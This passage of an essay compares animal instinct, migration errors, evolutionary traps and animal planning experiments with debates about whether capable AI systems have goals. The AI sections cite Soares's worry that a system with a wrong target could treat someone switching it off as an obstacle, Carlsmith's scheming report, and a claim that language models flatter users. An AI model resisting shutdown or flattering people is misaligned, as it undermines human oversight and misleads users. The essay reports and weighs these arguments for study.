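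Experienced white-throated sparrows, by contrast, did not head for their goal after a similar move. *Experienced migratory songbirds do not display goal-ward orientation after release* attributes this to flexibility in how birds navigate rather than to an inability to notice the displacement, and allows that the birds may have changed course later in their migration. A later correction is plausible, because Perdeck's adult starlings would also have looked lost if they had been followed only until November.

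Young cuckoos are the hardest case for the simple rule that young birds inherit only a compass direction. Other species raise them, so they have no parent to follow, yet those that researchers moved 1,800 km east from the Baltic coast to Kazan in Russia found their way back to the normal route. A compass direction alone should not have brought them back. Western University advertised a talk on a similar result, in which first-year migrants moved from Ontario to Saskatchewan corrected their course almost fully.

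Other species seem to inherit less than the starling. *Orientation of native versus translocated juvenile lesser spotted eagles* reports that young eagles released in Germany found the usual southeastern route only if they left while the adults were migrating. Most of the translocated birds left about five days too early and flew south instead. Similarly, young white storks flew in widely scattered directions when researchers held them back until every other stork had left.

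If a songbird inherited a programme such as "fly southwest for so many weeks, then south for so many more, then stop", delays could kill it. Chernetsov and Utvenko point out that birds lose a lot of time to bad weather and feeding stops, and that the migration season doesn't get longer to make up for it. A bird that followed the programme exactly could reach the end of it in the middle of the Sahara, where it would almost certainly die. Since many young songbirds do cross the desert, they probably have something better than a fixed schedule of directions.

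Migratory birds may inherit a response to the magnetic field at particular points on their route. Researchers in Sweden kept young thrush nightingales in an artificial magnetic field like that of northern Egypt, at the edge of the desert. The birds had never been there, but they put on more fat than birds kept in the Swedish field, as if preparing to cross the desert. When the researchers repeated the experiment, the effect appeared in early August but not later in the month, when all the birds fattened quickly. Northern wheatears in a comparable experiment did the opposite and gained less.

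After two days in a horizontal magnetic field, like the one at the magnetic equator, garden warblers tried to fly north in autumn instead of south. The same change in its magnetic compass would keep a bird that had really crossed the magnetic equator on course for southern Africa, but it is a mistake for a bird in a European cage. Marsh warblers and spotted flycatchers did not make this switch, so we can't assume that other species do.

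If these findings hold up, they partly support the lion argument and partly count against it. Extra cues make an instinct more robust against accidents on a natural journey, because the bird can respond to where it is rather than to how long it has been flying. But each extra cue can also mislead the bird in an unfamiliar environment. Much remains uncertain, and few groups have repeated each other's magnetic experiments. *Towards understanding the migratory system of birds* reports that the Dutch research institute NIOO-KNAW is now repeating Perdeck's design with hundreds of birds whose movements it can track.

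### The goose that rolls an egg that isn't there

Migration takes weeks and depends on many things at once, so ethologists learned more about how cue and response fit together from much shorter behaviours. The standard example is the greylag goose's retrieval of an egg from outside her nest, which Konrad Lorenz and the Dutch biologist Niko Tinbergen described in 1938. When a nesting goose sees an egg nearby, she stretches out her neck, hooks her bill over the egg and draws it back towards her breast. As the egg wobbles, she moves her bill from side to side to keep it from rolling away.

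If an experimenter takes the egg away after the goose has started to pull it, she still draws her bill carefully all the way back to the nest. The side-to-side movements stop, however, because there is no longer an egg to steer.

Lorenz and Tinbergen concluded that the behaviour has two components. The pull is a *fixed action pattern*, a stereotyped movement that an animal tends to complete once it is triggered. The steering depends on continuous feedback from the egg. The pull fits the idea that instinct is rigid, but the steering, which is also unlearned and happens in the same few seconds, fits it poorly.

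Geese will also retrieve objects that only roughly resemble an egg. This does almost no harm in a meadow where an egg is the only smooth round thing near the nest, and a stricter test might lead a goose to abandon an egg because it was muddy.

### The beaver and the loudspeaker

A beaver's dam looks planned. In the 1960s the Swedish zoologist Lars Wilsson raised young beavers that had never seen a dam. When he gave them running water, they built one, using much the same movements as wild beavers. When he then played a recording of running water through a loudspeaker, they piled building material near the loudspeaker, though there was no stream there to block.

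In a natural stream, the sound of running water usually comes from where water is escaping, so a beaver that puts sticks where it hears the sound will usually mend the leak. When the sound comes from a loudspeaker, there is no leak to mend, so following the cue no longer serves its purpose.

Field experiments by the French zoologist P. B. Richard suggest that beavers use more than the sound of running water to find leaks. Wild beavers did pile material near a loudspeaker playing that sound, but only after a considerable time. When Richard drained a pond through a pipe that took in water silently, well upstream and near the bottom, the beavers eventually found the opening and plugged it. They must have been responding to something else, perhaps the current or the falling water level. A beaver that can detect a leak by several cues is harder to fool than one that relies on a single cue, although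 it is unclear how much of the wild beavers' success came from experience with earlier leaks.

### Evolutionary traps

Misleading cues led Wilsson's beavers to waste some sticks, but in the wild they can lead an animal to die or lose its offspring. In *Ecological and evolutionary traps*, Schlaepfer, Runge and Sherman (2002) called this an evolutionary trap, a term they applied to environments that people have suddenly altered.

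The term "trap" does not cover every failure in a new place. A lion that starved in the Sahara would be in a trap only if some cue there had drawn it away from food or water it could otherwise have had.

The mating instinct of the male Australian jewel beetle, *Julodimorpha bakewelli*, can fail around beer bottles. In the early 1980s the biologists Darryl Gwynne and David Rentz noticed males trying to mate with discarded bottles by a roadside in Western Australia. The bottles were brown and shiny, with small bumps near the base that reflected light much as the female's wing cases do. Gwynne and Rentz put out four more bottles, and within half an hour two of them had attracted males. The beetles stayed unless someone removed them, and ants attacked one while it was trying to mate. A wine bottle of a different shade of brown, without the bumps, attracted none.

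The males' eyesight and mating movements worked normally. For most of the species' history, anything large, brown, shiny and bumpy on the ground was almost certainly a female, so a male did well to approach it without checking further. The bottle may even have been more attractive than a real female, since it had the same features on a larger scale. Ethologists call such an object a *supernormal stimulus*.

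Turtle hatchlings meet the same problem on lit beaches. They tend to crawl away from the dark, raised outline of dunes and vegetation and towards the lower, brighter horizon over the water. Hotels and streetlights can make the land side brighter, and hatchlings then crawl inland, where they dry out, run into predators or end up on roads. Because hatchlings have no chance to correct this response, people change the cue instead. They can reduce the deaths by shielding the lamps or using long-wavelength light, to which hatchlings respond less.

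The two traps differ in what the animal could have learned. A male beetle's failure to mate with a bottle gives him some evidence of his mistake, and in principle he could give up and avoid bottles afterwards, though Gwynne and Rentz saw no sign of this. A hatchling crawls down the beach only once, and if it goes the wrong way, it probably gets no clear evidence of the mistake until something kills it.

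### The wasp that was supposed to repeat itself for ever

The most famous story about the stupidity of instinct concerns a digger wasp of the genus *Sphex*. The wasp paralyses a cricket and drags it to her burrow as food for her young. She leaves it at the entrance, goes in to inspect the burrow, then comes out and pulls the cricket inside. If an observer moves the cricket a few centimetres while she is underground, she drags it back to the entrance and inspects the burrow again. If the observer moves it again, she repeats the inspection. The French naturalist Jean-Henri Fabre, who published the observation in 1879, wrote that he moved one wasp's cricket forty times and she never changed her routine.

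Philosophers and cognitive scientists have retold the wasp story for decades. Douglas Hofstadter coined the word "sphexish" for behaviour that looks intelligent but turns out to be a mechanical routine, and Daniel Dennett used the wasp to ask whether humans are just a more complicated version of the same thing.

Keijzer (2013), in *The Sphex story*, traced the anecdote back to its source and found that the usual version leaves out Fabre's repeat of the experiment in another colony. There, after two or three repetitions, the wasps stopped leaving the cricket outside and dragged it straight into the burrow. Later writers described only the wasps that kept repeating the routine. Keijzer argues that the story survived because it conveniently illustrated the difference between insects and humans.

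The omission matters for the lion argument because the wasp is the usual example of inflexible instinct. Fabre's second colony suggests that at least some wasps changed a standard sequence after it failed a few times. This would count as learning under the definition used here if the change lasted, but two or three trials with a cricket don't establish that it did.

The wasp that inspected her burrow forty times had some reason to check it. While she was away fetching the cricket, another insect could have entered the burrow or part of it could have collapsed. A look inside takes a few seconds, while losing an egg wastes hours of digging and hunting. In the wild, a cricket that had moved was also a reasonable sign that something had disturbed the site, so the first few repetitions may well have been sensible. The fortieth looks mechanical, but wasps' ancestors are unlikely to have met a naturalist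 who kept moving the cricket that many times.

### Which part fails, and can experience repair it?

In nearly all of these cases the response still works. The beetle can mate, the hatchling can crawl and the beaver can build, whereas a lion's body is wrong for chasing prey over sand. The goose pulling at nothing is the closest to a failed response, but even she would have succeeded if the egg had stayed where it was.

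Instincts usually fail when a cue no longer indicates what it used to. Light no longer indicates the sea, and a bumpy brown surface no longer indicates a female. The starling's case is slightly different. A starling in Switzerland can still fly southwest, but that direction leads to the right place only from the right starting point, and a first-year bird apparently has no way to check where it started.

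An animal can't move the hotel or take the bottle away, so experience would have to change the link between cue and response. It is hard to say how often this happens, because biologists tend to write up striking failures, and an animal that avoided a trap after a bad experience would attract much less attention. Among the migrants, experience often fixes the error, but not always. Adult starlings correct for a displacement that young ones can't. Streaked shearwaters, seabirds that generally avoid flying over land, show the same difference in their natural migration. Adults leaving their colonies in Japan go around the main island, while young birds fly straight across it. Adult hooded crows, however, settled in the wrong place even though they had made the journey before.

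An animal can learn to correct a failing instinct only if it survives its failures, can notice them, and meets the same situation again. Suppose, for illustration, that an animal needs five failures before it changes its behaviour. If it has a 95% chance of surviving each failure, it has about a 77% chance of surviving all five. If it has a 50% chance each time, that falls to about 3%. A hatchling on a lit beach might notice its failure, but it does not survive long enough to learn from it, and it does not face the same situation again. The problem has to be fixed by people changing the lights or by selection over generations.

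Hunting is much more forgiving. A lion fails at many hunts even in its native habitat, but it usually survives and soon gets another chance. If its inherited way of stalking worked badly in a new place, it would find out quickly and with little harm, provided it had enough food and water to keep trying. The turtle and the beetle are therefore evidence that instinct can fail outside its ancestral environment, but they are poor guides to what a well-supplied lion would do there.

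## Do animals pursue long-term goals?

A lion may hold a territory for years, which is a long-term end even under the argument about the Sahara. That end could be a represented goal, which the lion anticipates, or only an as-if goal. On an ordinary day, the lion would behave the same way in either case. We can distinguish them when the usual behaviour stops working, because only an animal that anticipates the outcome has a reason to try something else.

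### A squirrel's first autumn

A squirrel born in spring buries nuts in autumn, before it has lived through a winter, so it cannot have learned from experience that food will run out. The Austrian ethologist Irenäus Eibl-Eibesfeldt raised squirrels alone, on liquid food, with nothing to dig in. When he gave them nuts, they ate their fill and then tried to bury the rest. They scratched at the hard floor, pushed each nut down with their snouts and made covering movements over it, though it still lay in full view.

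Winter food is therefore an as-if goal for a young squirrel. These squirrels don't seem to have represented even the goal of hiding the nut, since they stopped while it was still visible. Older squirrels are harder to judge because they have dug up their own stores in the cold and may have learned what the stores are for. Burying a nut could therefore serve an as-if goal in a squirrel's first autumn and a represented one in its third.

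*Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), explains why natural selection gave squirrels an urge to hide nuts rather than a plan. A squirrel that hoarded to pass on its genes would need to understand winter, eating, mating and the links between them. Its ancestors had to survive winters long before any of them could understand this, and a slight urge to hide nuts kept more of them alive until spring. Such an urge can be useful even if it is inefficient, and in the few studies that exist, squirrels failed to recover more than 70% of the nuts they hid.

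The evolutionary psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides generalised the point by calling organisms "adaptation-executers" rather than fitness-maximisers. In their view, a lioness feeds her cubs because of mechanisms she inherited, and she doesn't need to know that the cubs carry her genes. Humans are the best evidence for this view, because they understand how reproduction works and often use that knowledge to prevent it. An Egyptian medical papyrus from about 1850 BCE contains recipes for contraceptives.

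Some animals probably do have represented goals. An inherited mechanism can itself be an ability to anticipate something and pursue it. Perdeck's adult starlings, which eventually turned towards winter quarters they knew, probably had a represented destination, and the lions that Stander credits with mental maps of their food patches may have one too. Neither animal needs to anticipate descendants to have such a goal. The useful question about an animal is therefore how far ahead its represented goals reach.

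### Does the animal expect its reward?

A rat that presses a lever for food may do so because it expects the food, or simply because earlier rewards strengthened its tendency to press whenever it sees the lever. In 1981, Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson found a way to test which explanation was right. They trained hungry rats to press a lever for one kind of food pellet and gave them a second kind for free. Then, in sessions without the lever, they made the rats ill after they ate one of the two kinds. Finally, they put the lever back but no longer gave any pellets for pressing it.

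Rats that had become averse to the pellets they earned by pressing a lever pressed less than rats that had become averse to pellets they were given free. The first group had never received a pellet from the lever after becoming averse to it, so they could not have learned by pressing that pressing was no longer worthwhile. They must have combined two things they knew, that the lever produced this pellet and that this pellet was now bad. Psychologists call the procedure *outcome devaluation*. Experimenters must withhold the pellets during the test, because otherwise the rats could learn the new consequence by pressing.

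The result depends on how much practice the rats have had. Adams reported in 1982 that rats that had made 500 rewarded presses kept pressing after the same treatment, while rats that had made only 100 cut back. The longer training had apparently turned a goal-directed action into a habit. An action can therefore start out guided by a represented goal and continue without one, so an experienced hunter might anticipate less during a stalk than a beginner.

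Researchers could run the test on a penned lioness by making the meat of one prey species sickening to her, then seeing whether she still stalked a living animal of that species the first time she met one. If she did not, that would show only that she anticipated a meal a few minutes away.

### Needs the animal does not feel yet

Adams and Dickinson's rats were hungry when they pressed the lever, so they were working for something they already wanted. The *Bischof-Köhler hypothesis* holds that animals other than humans can only pursue what they want now, because they cannot set aside their present state to consider what they will want later. *Route-planning and the comparative study of future-thinking* (Thom and Clayton, 2015) describes disproving this hypothesis as the gold standard in research on animal planning. A squirrel that buries nuts when it is full does not disprove it, since the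 squirrel may not be considering next winter. An experiment has to rule out both a present desire for the reward and an inherited routine that happens to prepare for the future.

The hypothesis overstates how well humans predict their future wishes. *"These pretzels are making me thirsty" so I'll have water tomorrow* (2021) discusses evidence that adults also misjudge what they will want later when a strong present state, such as thirst, interferes. An animal that fails a planning test may likewise have some idea of the future that its current hunger overrides.

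Western scrub-jays provided the best-known evidence against the hypothesis. In 2007 Caroline Raby and colleagues taught the birds that they would wake up in one of two compartments and would get breakfast in only one of them. One evening, after the jays had eaten, the researchers unexpectedly gave them whole pine nuts that they could store. The jays put about three times as many in the compartment where they had gone without breakfast as in the other.

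*Episodic memory in animals?* (2025) also describes a second experiment, in which the jays always got peanuts for breakfast in one compartment and dog kibble in the other. When they could store both foods in the evening, they tended to put each in the compartment where they would not get it for breakfast.

The jays had just eaten, so present hunger is a poor explanation for why they stored food. But a jay that has been hungry in a particular place may store food there because the place reminds it of hunger, without thinking about tomorrow. The second experiment is harder to explain that way, though a tendency to spread each kind of food around would produce the same result. Scrub-jays also routinely store food in the wild, so selection may have given them an excellent system that works only for deciding where to put nuts.

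Evidence from other species is mixed. *Five Breakthroughs* (2021), a review of brain evolution, reports that several primates anticipate future needs but that rodents failed to. Researchers who followed five wild female chimpanzees for 275 days found that they left their nests earlier when breakfast was fruit that other animals were likely to eat first. This suggests planning, but the chimpanzees may already have been hungry when they left, in which case they were acting on a present need.

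### Saving a tool for later

In an Estonian story, a girl dreams of a party where she can't eat the dessert because she has no spoon. The next night she takes a spoon to bed. Psychologists named the *spoon test* after this story. In the test, an animal must choose a tool in one place and keep it for later use in another. The objection about food storage applies less to this test, particularly if the species doesn't use that kind of tool in the wild.

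Mulcahy and Call (2006), in *Apes save tools for future use*, tested bonobos and orangutans that had learned to get grapes out of a container by inserting a plastic pipe. According to Science News' *Mental Leap*, each ape saw the container behind a transparent panel, together with the pipe and three useless objects. It could carry something away to a waiting room, then return an hour later and use whatever it brought back. Six apes had 16 attempts each and succeeded in 7 on average, though one succeeded 15 times and another only twice. An ape that always carried off one object at random would have succeeded about 4 times.

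The best bonobo and the best orangutan then faced a delay of 14 hours. Live Science's *In the Tool Shed, Apes Plan Ahead* reports 11 overnight trials and Science News reports 16, but both put the success rate at about half or higher. In a third experiment, apes succeeded even though they could not see the apparatus while choosing. Mulcahy was most impressed by an orangutan that returned with the wrong object and reshaped it until it worked. This was clever, but the grapes were already in front of her, so it provides little evidence of foresight.

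The comparative psychologist Daniel Povinelli was not persuaded, because the apes had been trained with the pipe and knew nothing about the other objects, which he said "might as well be books of Shakespeare". Most of the apes also began bringing the pipe back consistently only about halfway through the experiment, as one would expect if they were gradually learning to associate it with grapes.

Mulcahy and Call tried to rule out the explanation that the apes had only learned to associate the tool with a reward. In their last experiment, four apes were rewarded for bringing back the right tool but had no chance to use it. Two never brought it and the others seldom did, which suggests that an association between tool and reward is not enough. But the reward came long after the apes had picked up the tool, and that delay makes the association itself difficult to learn.

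Kabadayi and Osvath (2017), in *Ravens parallel great apes in flexible planning for tool-use and bartering*, tested planning in five hand-raised ravens. The birds learned to open a box by dropping a stone into it and to trade a bottle cap to a person for food. Wild ravens rarely use tools, and nobody has seen them barter. Each raven then chose from a tray that held the useful item and three useless ones. In two of the experiments, the tray also held a small piece of food, which the raven could take immediately if it gave up the chance of something better.

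| Experiment | Delay before use | Food on the tray | Ravens chose the stone | Ravens chose the bottle cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 minutes | No | 50 of 56 (89%) | 143 of 144 (99%) |
| 2 | 17 hours | No | 17 of 18 (94%) | 24 of 24 (100%) |
| 3 | 15 minutes | Yes | 31 of 42 (74%) | 41 of 56 (73%) |
| 4 | None | Yes | 42 of 42 (100%) | 56 of 56 (100%) |

Kabadayi and Osvath emphasise the first trials, in which every raven chose the useful item before experiencing the delay. They also think the difference between experiments 3 and 4 shows that the ravens took time into account, because ravens that valued the item for its own sake should have chosen it equally often in both.

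### How much can association explain?

Before the first test with the bottle cap, however, the ravens had exchanged a bottle cap for food 35 times. They had also had a chance to learn that the other objects were useless. In *What can associative learning do for planning?*, Lind (2018) examined whether this training alone could explain the results by simulating the ape and raven experiments with a learner that cannot imagine the future.

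The learner keeps two kinds of record. One, *v*, is the value of doing something in response to what it perceives, such as taking the stone when it sees the stone. The other, *w*, is the value of perceiving something in its own right. Suppose that the animal perceives S, does B, and then perceives S′. The records change as follows:

change in v(S→B) = α × [u(S′) + w(S′) − v(S→B)]

change in w(S) = α × [u(S′) + w(S′) − w(S)]

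u(S′) is the inborn value of what comes next, which is high for food and zero for a stone. The learning rate α sets how much one experience changes the record. Because w(S′) appears in both equations, value spreads backwards from food to whatever reliably comes before it. Psychologists call this *conditioned reinforcement*, and animal trainers rely on it when they teach a rabbit to work for the sound of a clicker.

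Lind gave the food a value of 6 and set the learning rate at 0.2. If we ignore the small costs he also included and start both w values at zero, the first success at the box raises the value of seeing the box to 1.2. The next time the raven picks up a stone and comes to the box, some of that value passes to the stone, whose value rises from 0 to 0.24. The box's value then rises to 2.16, and the following time the stone's rises to about 0.62. After enough repetitions, both are worth nearly as much as the food.

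The learner usually does whatever has the highest value. If taking the stone has a value close to 6 and taking the small piece of food has a value of 2, it takes the stone about 98% of the time. An observer would call this self-control, but the learner hasn't anticipated anything. Lind suggests that a hunting cat's patience could develop the same way, with waiting acquiring a high value of its own when prey is far away. A lioness might therefore stalk prey for many minutes without imagining the kill.

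The simulations reproduced the main results, including some that look like foresight. Ravens did better than apes because they had more training and had learned that the other objects were useless. Their performance became perfect in experiment 4 because every correct choice led straight to food, whereas only every second correct choice did when there was a delay. When Lind removed *w* and left only direct links between perceptions and actions, the simulated ravens took the small piece of food more and more often.

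The real ravens chose the stone more often than the simulated ones, and the simulation fit worst on Mulcahy and Call's last experiment. Lind also had to guess what the animals knew before the experiments began. But he used the same learning settings throughout instead of adjusting them for each experiment. He concludes only that nobody can rule out an associative explanation, and he leaves out the food-storing birds, whose inherited specialisations his model doesn't cover.

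That is a serious problem for the spoon test as researchers had used it, because an animal could pass by valuing the tool without anticipating its use. *Great apes can defer exchange* (2013), which showed that chimpanzees and orangutans can keep tokens for later trade, had already acknowledged that the apes may have picked up the tokens simply because of the rewards they had brought. Past rewards can also mislead young children. In a 2018 study, children under five saw a problem and then chose between two previously rewarded objects, only one of which would solve it. They chose at random, although they clearly remembered the problem.

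### A crow that must choose the right tool

*New Caledonian crows plan for specific future tool use* (Boeckle, Schiestl and colleagues, 2020) describes a test that crows could not pass just by choosing a generally valuable tool. The team, which included both sceptics and supporters of animal planning, registered the design in advance. The crows learned to use a stick with a tube, a stone with a collapsing platform, and a hook with a food dispenser.

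The crows also learned a fixed sequence of events. A crow saw a baited apparatus for one minute and then went to another compartment. After five minutes it chose one of five objects, and ten minutes later it got access to the apparatus. During this training the apparatus was always the tube, so when a tool was the right choice, it was the stick.

In the test, the crow saw either the platform or the dispenser instead. The tray still held all three tools, along with a ball and a piece of apple. A crow that relied on past rewards in this sequence should have taken the stick, which was now always wrong. Instead, three of the four crows that reached the test chose the correct tool in 9, 7 and 7 of 10 trials, and the fourth did so in 3. Random choice among the five objects would give 2. The crows never took the ball or the apple, so they may have been choosing among only three objects, but the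 same three crows did better than chance on that assumption too.

This is stronger evidence than the ape and raven experiments, but it comes from only a few birds, as five of the original nine crows did not get through the training. Boeckle and colleagues also can't completely rule out association. The crows had learned outside this sequence that stones go with the platform, so remembering the platform might have made the stone attractive even if the crow didn't expect to see the platform again.

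One suggested control is to let a crow watch someone remove or destroy the apparatus before it chooses between the stone and the apple. A crow that anticipates using the stone as a tool should then take the apple, while a crow that is drawn to stones only because it remembers the platform should still take the stone. The first trial would matter most, because a crow that took the stone and went hungry could learn to take the apple in later trials.

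Outcome devaluation could also distinguish between the accounts. Researchers could teach ravens to exchange bottle caps for one particular food, then make that food unattractive when no bottle caps are around. A raven that learns like Lind's model would still choose the bottle cap on the next test, because the cap's stored value changes only when the raven goes through the sequence again. A raven that anticipates the food should choose the cap less often.

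Neither test would settle the Bischof-Köhler hypothesis, since the animals could want the reward at the moment of choosing. A test that could settle it would require an animal to prepare for something it does not want now but will want later. Kabadayi and Osvath cite experiments in which scrub-jays and Eurasian jays did roughly this, but both species store food. The same result with a tool or a token would be much more convincing.

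### Does success at long tasks require wanting?

Soares thinks competence at long tasks reveals something about a system's goals, even if nobody can look inside the system. When he made this argument in 2023, AI systems were much worse at such tasks than they are now and showed little sign of wanting anything. He considered these almost the same fact. He says a system "wants" an outcome if it brings the outcome about from many starting points and despite many kinds of obstacles. He means this as a description of behaviour and makes no claim about feelings. We don't say that a blender wants to blend apples, but we might if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in.

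He starts from the fact that the world is unpredictable. Anyone who builds a power station or runs a long series of experiments will meet problems they didn't plan for. A system that switched to a new goal at every problem would seldom finish. So a system that reliably finishes must keep returning to the same goal, which is what he means by wanting.

He also claims, with less argument, that a system's target need not be the one its developers trained it for. His example is humans, whom evolution selected for leaving descendants but who ended up wanting good meals and friends who admire them. Together the two claims are alarming, because a system that is good at getting round obstacles and has the wrong target might treat a person who tries to switch it off as another obstacle.

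Critics replied that the word "want" changes meaning halfway through the argument. A chess program finds a way to win against almost any defence, yet does nothing if its opponent tips over the board. Soares accepts that chess involves some want-like behaviour and treats wanting as a matter of degree. The critics argue that we may learn nothing about what a system would do to a person from how well it steers toward a goal in one domain.

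Suppose that a language model gives excellent advice on how to achieve X, and equally good advice on Y when somebody asks about Y. If the model wants anything, the user can change what it wants by typing a different request. The worry about AI depends on wants that people can't replace so easily, and doing well at long tasks doesn't show that a system has them.

Soares argued earlier that advice given in advance isn't enough for a long project. A plan for a programme of biological research would need a branch for every possible result of every experiment, which would make it too big to write down. Something therefore has to keep reasoning as the results come in. Critics answered that the user could ask the model again after each result.

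That answer is right about the model, but someone or something must keep questioning it. If a simple program sends the model the question, carries out the advice, checks the result and asks again, the program and the model together fit Soares's definition, even if the model alone does not. Similarly, a company can pursue an aim for decades although few of its employees care about it.

Soares is probably right that success at long, unpredictable tasks requires a stable target somewhere, but that doesn't imply that the target is inside the model or reaches beyond the task. Its location matters because people can correct a target in a written instruction as long as they can still edit the instruction, whereas a target that training has spread through a network may be much harder to change.

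### Goals as predictions

The AI researcher Rohin Shah doubts that we can infer goals from competence. In *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* (2018), he compares two programs that play noughts and crosses perfectly. One reads the rules and searches for the best move, while the other looks up each position in a table of moves. Nobody could tell them apart in a normal game. But if the rules change so that three in a row loses, the searching program still plays perfectly, while the lookup program plays terribly.

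For Shah, saying that a system has a goal means predicting what it will do in new circumstances. The lookup table resembles the squirrel with its nut on the hard floor, and nobody could have discovered this by watching it in the kind of situation it was prepared for.

Shah also suspects that people attribute goals when they have no better explanation, as when they explained rain by the will of a god and the complexity of living things by a designer. Knowing how a system came about often allows more detailed predictions than attributing a goal to it. The program OpenAI Five learned a video game by playing against itself, so an observer could guess that it would cope badly with tactics that never came up in those games. Shah objects to treating intelligence itself as proof of a goal. He does not conclude that AI systems lack goals, and he agrees that badly chosen goals would be dangerous in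 a system that had them.

Joe Carlsmith's report *Scheming AIs* places systems on a spectrum. "Sphexish" systems, at one end, are named after the wasp that kept inspecting her burrow, and their useful behaviour comes from rules that fail when conditions change. Systems at the other end reason about how to reach an outcome and adjust when something blocks them. Carlsmith puts humans in the middle, since a person can work out how to do an unfamiliar task but also eat biscuits without deciding to.

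He thinks reasoning works better when situations vary, and rules work better when speed matters in a familiar setting. A bond trader with good instincts may beat one who reasons through each trade, but the same instincts would fail in another market. If this applies to AI, very capable systems may still do much of their work without representing the final outcome.

### Does AI inherit the drives of evolved creatures?

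Soares uses evolution as a model of what training might do to a machine. In *The Resource Frame* (revised January 2026), the engineer Eric Drexler argues that this comparison misleads people about what goals a capable machine will have. Natural selection acts on whole organisms. An animal that dies before it breeds passes nothing on, so every ability that animals inherit evolved in the service of survival and reproduction.

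AI developers adjust a network's internal numbers to reduce its errors on training tasks, and they keep designs that produce useful systems. They don't select for the system's own survival. Even an unsuccessful version contributes, because developers improve it step by step through training instead of discarding it. Drexler finds the breeding of domestic animals a closer comparison than natural selection, because breeders favoured dogs and cattle that suited people, often making them less able to live in the wild.

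He concludes that the ability to do a task when asked arises by default, but drives such as self-preservation don't. He thinks people could organise even enormous projects this way, with some systems proposing plans, others carrying out limited parts, and humans choosing between the options.

Drexler concedes that language models learn from text by and about people who want to live and gain power, so they can reproduce those patterns in some contexts. He also concedes that some kinds of training and design could produce persistent goals. But he thinks these risks depend on particular choices, so they are easier to prevent than a drive that came with intelligence itself would be.

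This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that every intelligent system must want to survive, but a weaker reply to Soares, whose argument doesn't need an inherited survival instinct. A system with any stable target has a reason to avoid being switched off if being off would stop it from reaching that target. Drexler accepts this reasoning for systems that do pursue final goals, but denies that capable systems must pursue them. He also says he only needs to show that safe designs exist. Showing this is enough to refute a claim about all capable AI, but it doesn't tell us which designs companies will build.

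The squirrel example can support both sides. Yudkowsky and Soares's supplement suggests that current language models have acquired a tendency to flatter users that is something like the squirrel's urge to hoard. If so, training can produce drives that nobody intended, as Soares fears. But an urge to flatter is very different from a plan to survive, and it reflects what people rewarded, as Drexler would expect.

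### Could as-if goals get an AI past new obstacles?

An AI might complete long projects the way a squirrel prepares for winter, by doing things that lead to the right result without anticipating it. How much an AI could do this way depends on the kinds of obstacles it meets.

Some obstacles are new only in their details. A squirrel burying a nut in a new patch of soil, for example, can use the same movements as before. An AI with a wide enough range of trained responses could get through many such problems. Other obstacles make the usual response useless, as the hard floor did for Eibl-Eibesfeldt's squirrels. A system then has to notice that the step has failed and try another way, so it needs some representation of what the step was supposed to achieve.

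An example with invented numbers shows how much noticing failures helps. Suppose a project contains 100 new obstacles and the system's first response to each has a 95% chance of working. If the system never notices a failure, its chance of finishing is about 0.6%. If it notices every failure and gets one more try with the same odds, the chance rises to about 78%. This is the strongest part of Soares's case for a link between long tasks and steering.

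But noticing that a step has failed requires only a short-term goal. A lioness that loses one zebra can chase another without thinking about her cubs' adulthood, and repeated hunts help the cubs reach it. An AI could finish a long project in the same way, by pursuing a series of small goals that it represents, while the combined result is only an as-if goal. Most obstacles would affect a particular step, and the system could deal with them as they arose.

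This arrangement fails when each step still succeeds but the steps no longer lead to the final outcome. Suppose an AI is ordering parts for a bridge and the city cancels the bridge. Each order may still go through. To detect that the orders have become pointless, the system would have to represent the finished bridge as well as the next order. As-if goals could let an AI overcome obstacles that its training never contained, as long as the steps still lead to the final outcome. When they don't, either the system must represent what the steps were for or a person supervising it must know.

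## How does evolution divide competence between the genome and learning?

A squirrel that has never seen a winter can bury a nut, but it has to learn where the oaks are. Most animals combine inherited and learned competence in a similar way. The division depends on how much information a genome can hold and on whether a species' surroundings stay the same long enough for inherited knowledge to be useful.

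### How much fits in a genome?

The neuroscientist Anthony Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn from animal brains*, compared the information in a genome with the information needed to list every connection in a brain. DNA has four chemical letters, so each letter can carry 2 bits.

The genome of the roundworm *C. elegans* is more than large enough to specify which of its neurons connect. It has about 100 million letters, or 200 million bits, while the nervous system has 302 neurons joined by about 7,000 synapses (connections between neurons). A table recording whether each possible pair of neurons is connected would have 302 × 302 = 91,204 yes-or-no entries, so the genome could hold about 2,000 such tables. In an inbred strain, the wiring is in fact largely the same from worm to worm.

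The human genome has about 3 billion letters, or 6 billion bits, which is less than a gigabyte. A human brain has about 10^11 neurons with at least 1,000 synapses each, so at least 10^14 synapses. Picking out one neuron among 10^11 takes log₂(10^11) ≈ 37 bits. A list of all the connections would therefore need

10^14 × 37 = 3.7 × 10^15 bits,

about 600,000 times what the genome can hold. Zador calls this mismatch the *genomic bottleneck*. He puts it at six orders of magnitude or more, which is slightly too high on his own figures, but the exact number hardly matters. *Lost in translation* allows only one bit per synapse and still finds a shortfall of about 17,000 times. Both counts are generous to the genome, since they assume that all of it is available for wiring the brain.

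A human genome must therefore contain rules for growing a brain rather than a list of its connections. A very short rule, such as "connect each neuron to its four nearest neighbours", specifies a grid of any size. Other rules use chemical markers on cell surfaces, so that neurons with one marker connect to neurons with another. Development can also repeat the same small circuit many times, as it may in the cortex.

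Comparing the size of the genome with the number of connections in the brain doesn't establish that learning must supply whatever the genome leaves out. If rules generate the wiring, the wiring contains much less information than a list of its connections would suggest, and some of the remaining detail may be accidental. *Lost in translation* concludes that much of the brain's functional architecture cannot be the same in everyone, while Zador emphasises how much a compact set of rules can build. Both could be right about different parts of the brain.

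Zador also makes the stronger claim that most animal behaviour is innate. The bit count doesn't support this either, and he relies instead on what animals can do when very young. Colts walk within hours of birth, and spiders are born ready to hunt. Closely related species of deer mice dig burrows of different lengths and shapes, and a mouse raised by a foster mother of another species still digs the burrow of its biological parents. These are good examples of complex unlearned behaviour, but they don't show what share of an adult lion's competence is unlearned.

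In many of Zador's examples, an ability is partly inherited and partly learned. Rats have *place cells*, neurons that become active when the rat is in a particular spot. A map made of these cells appears the first time a young rat explores outside the nest, so the ability to form one is innate, but the rat forms a new map for each new environment. Monkeys raised without seeing faces prefer faces when they first see them, but they must learn whose face is whose.

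### A small network that builds a large one

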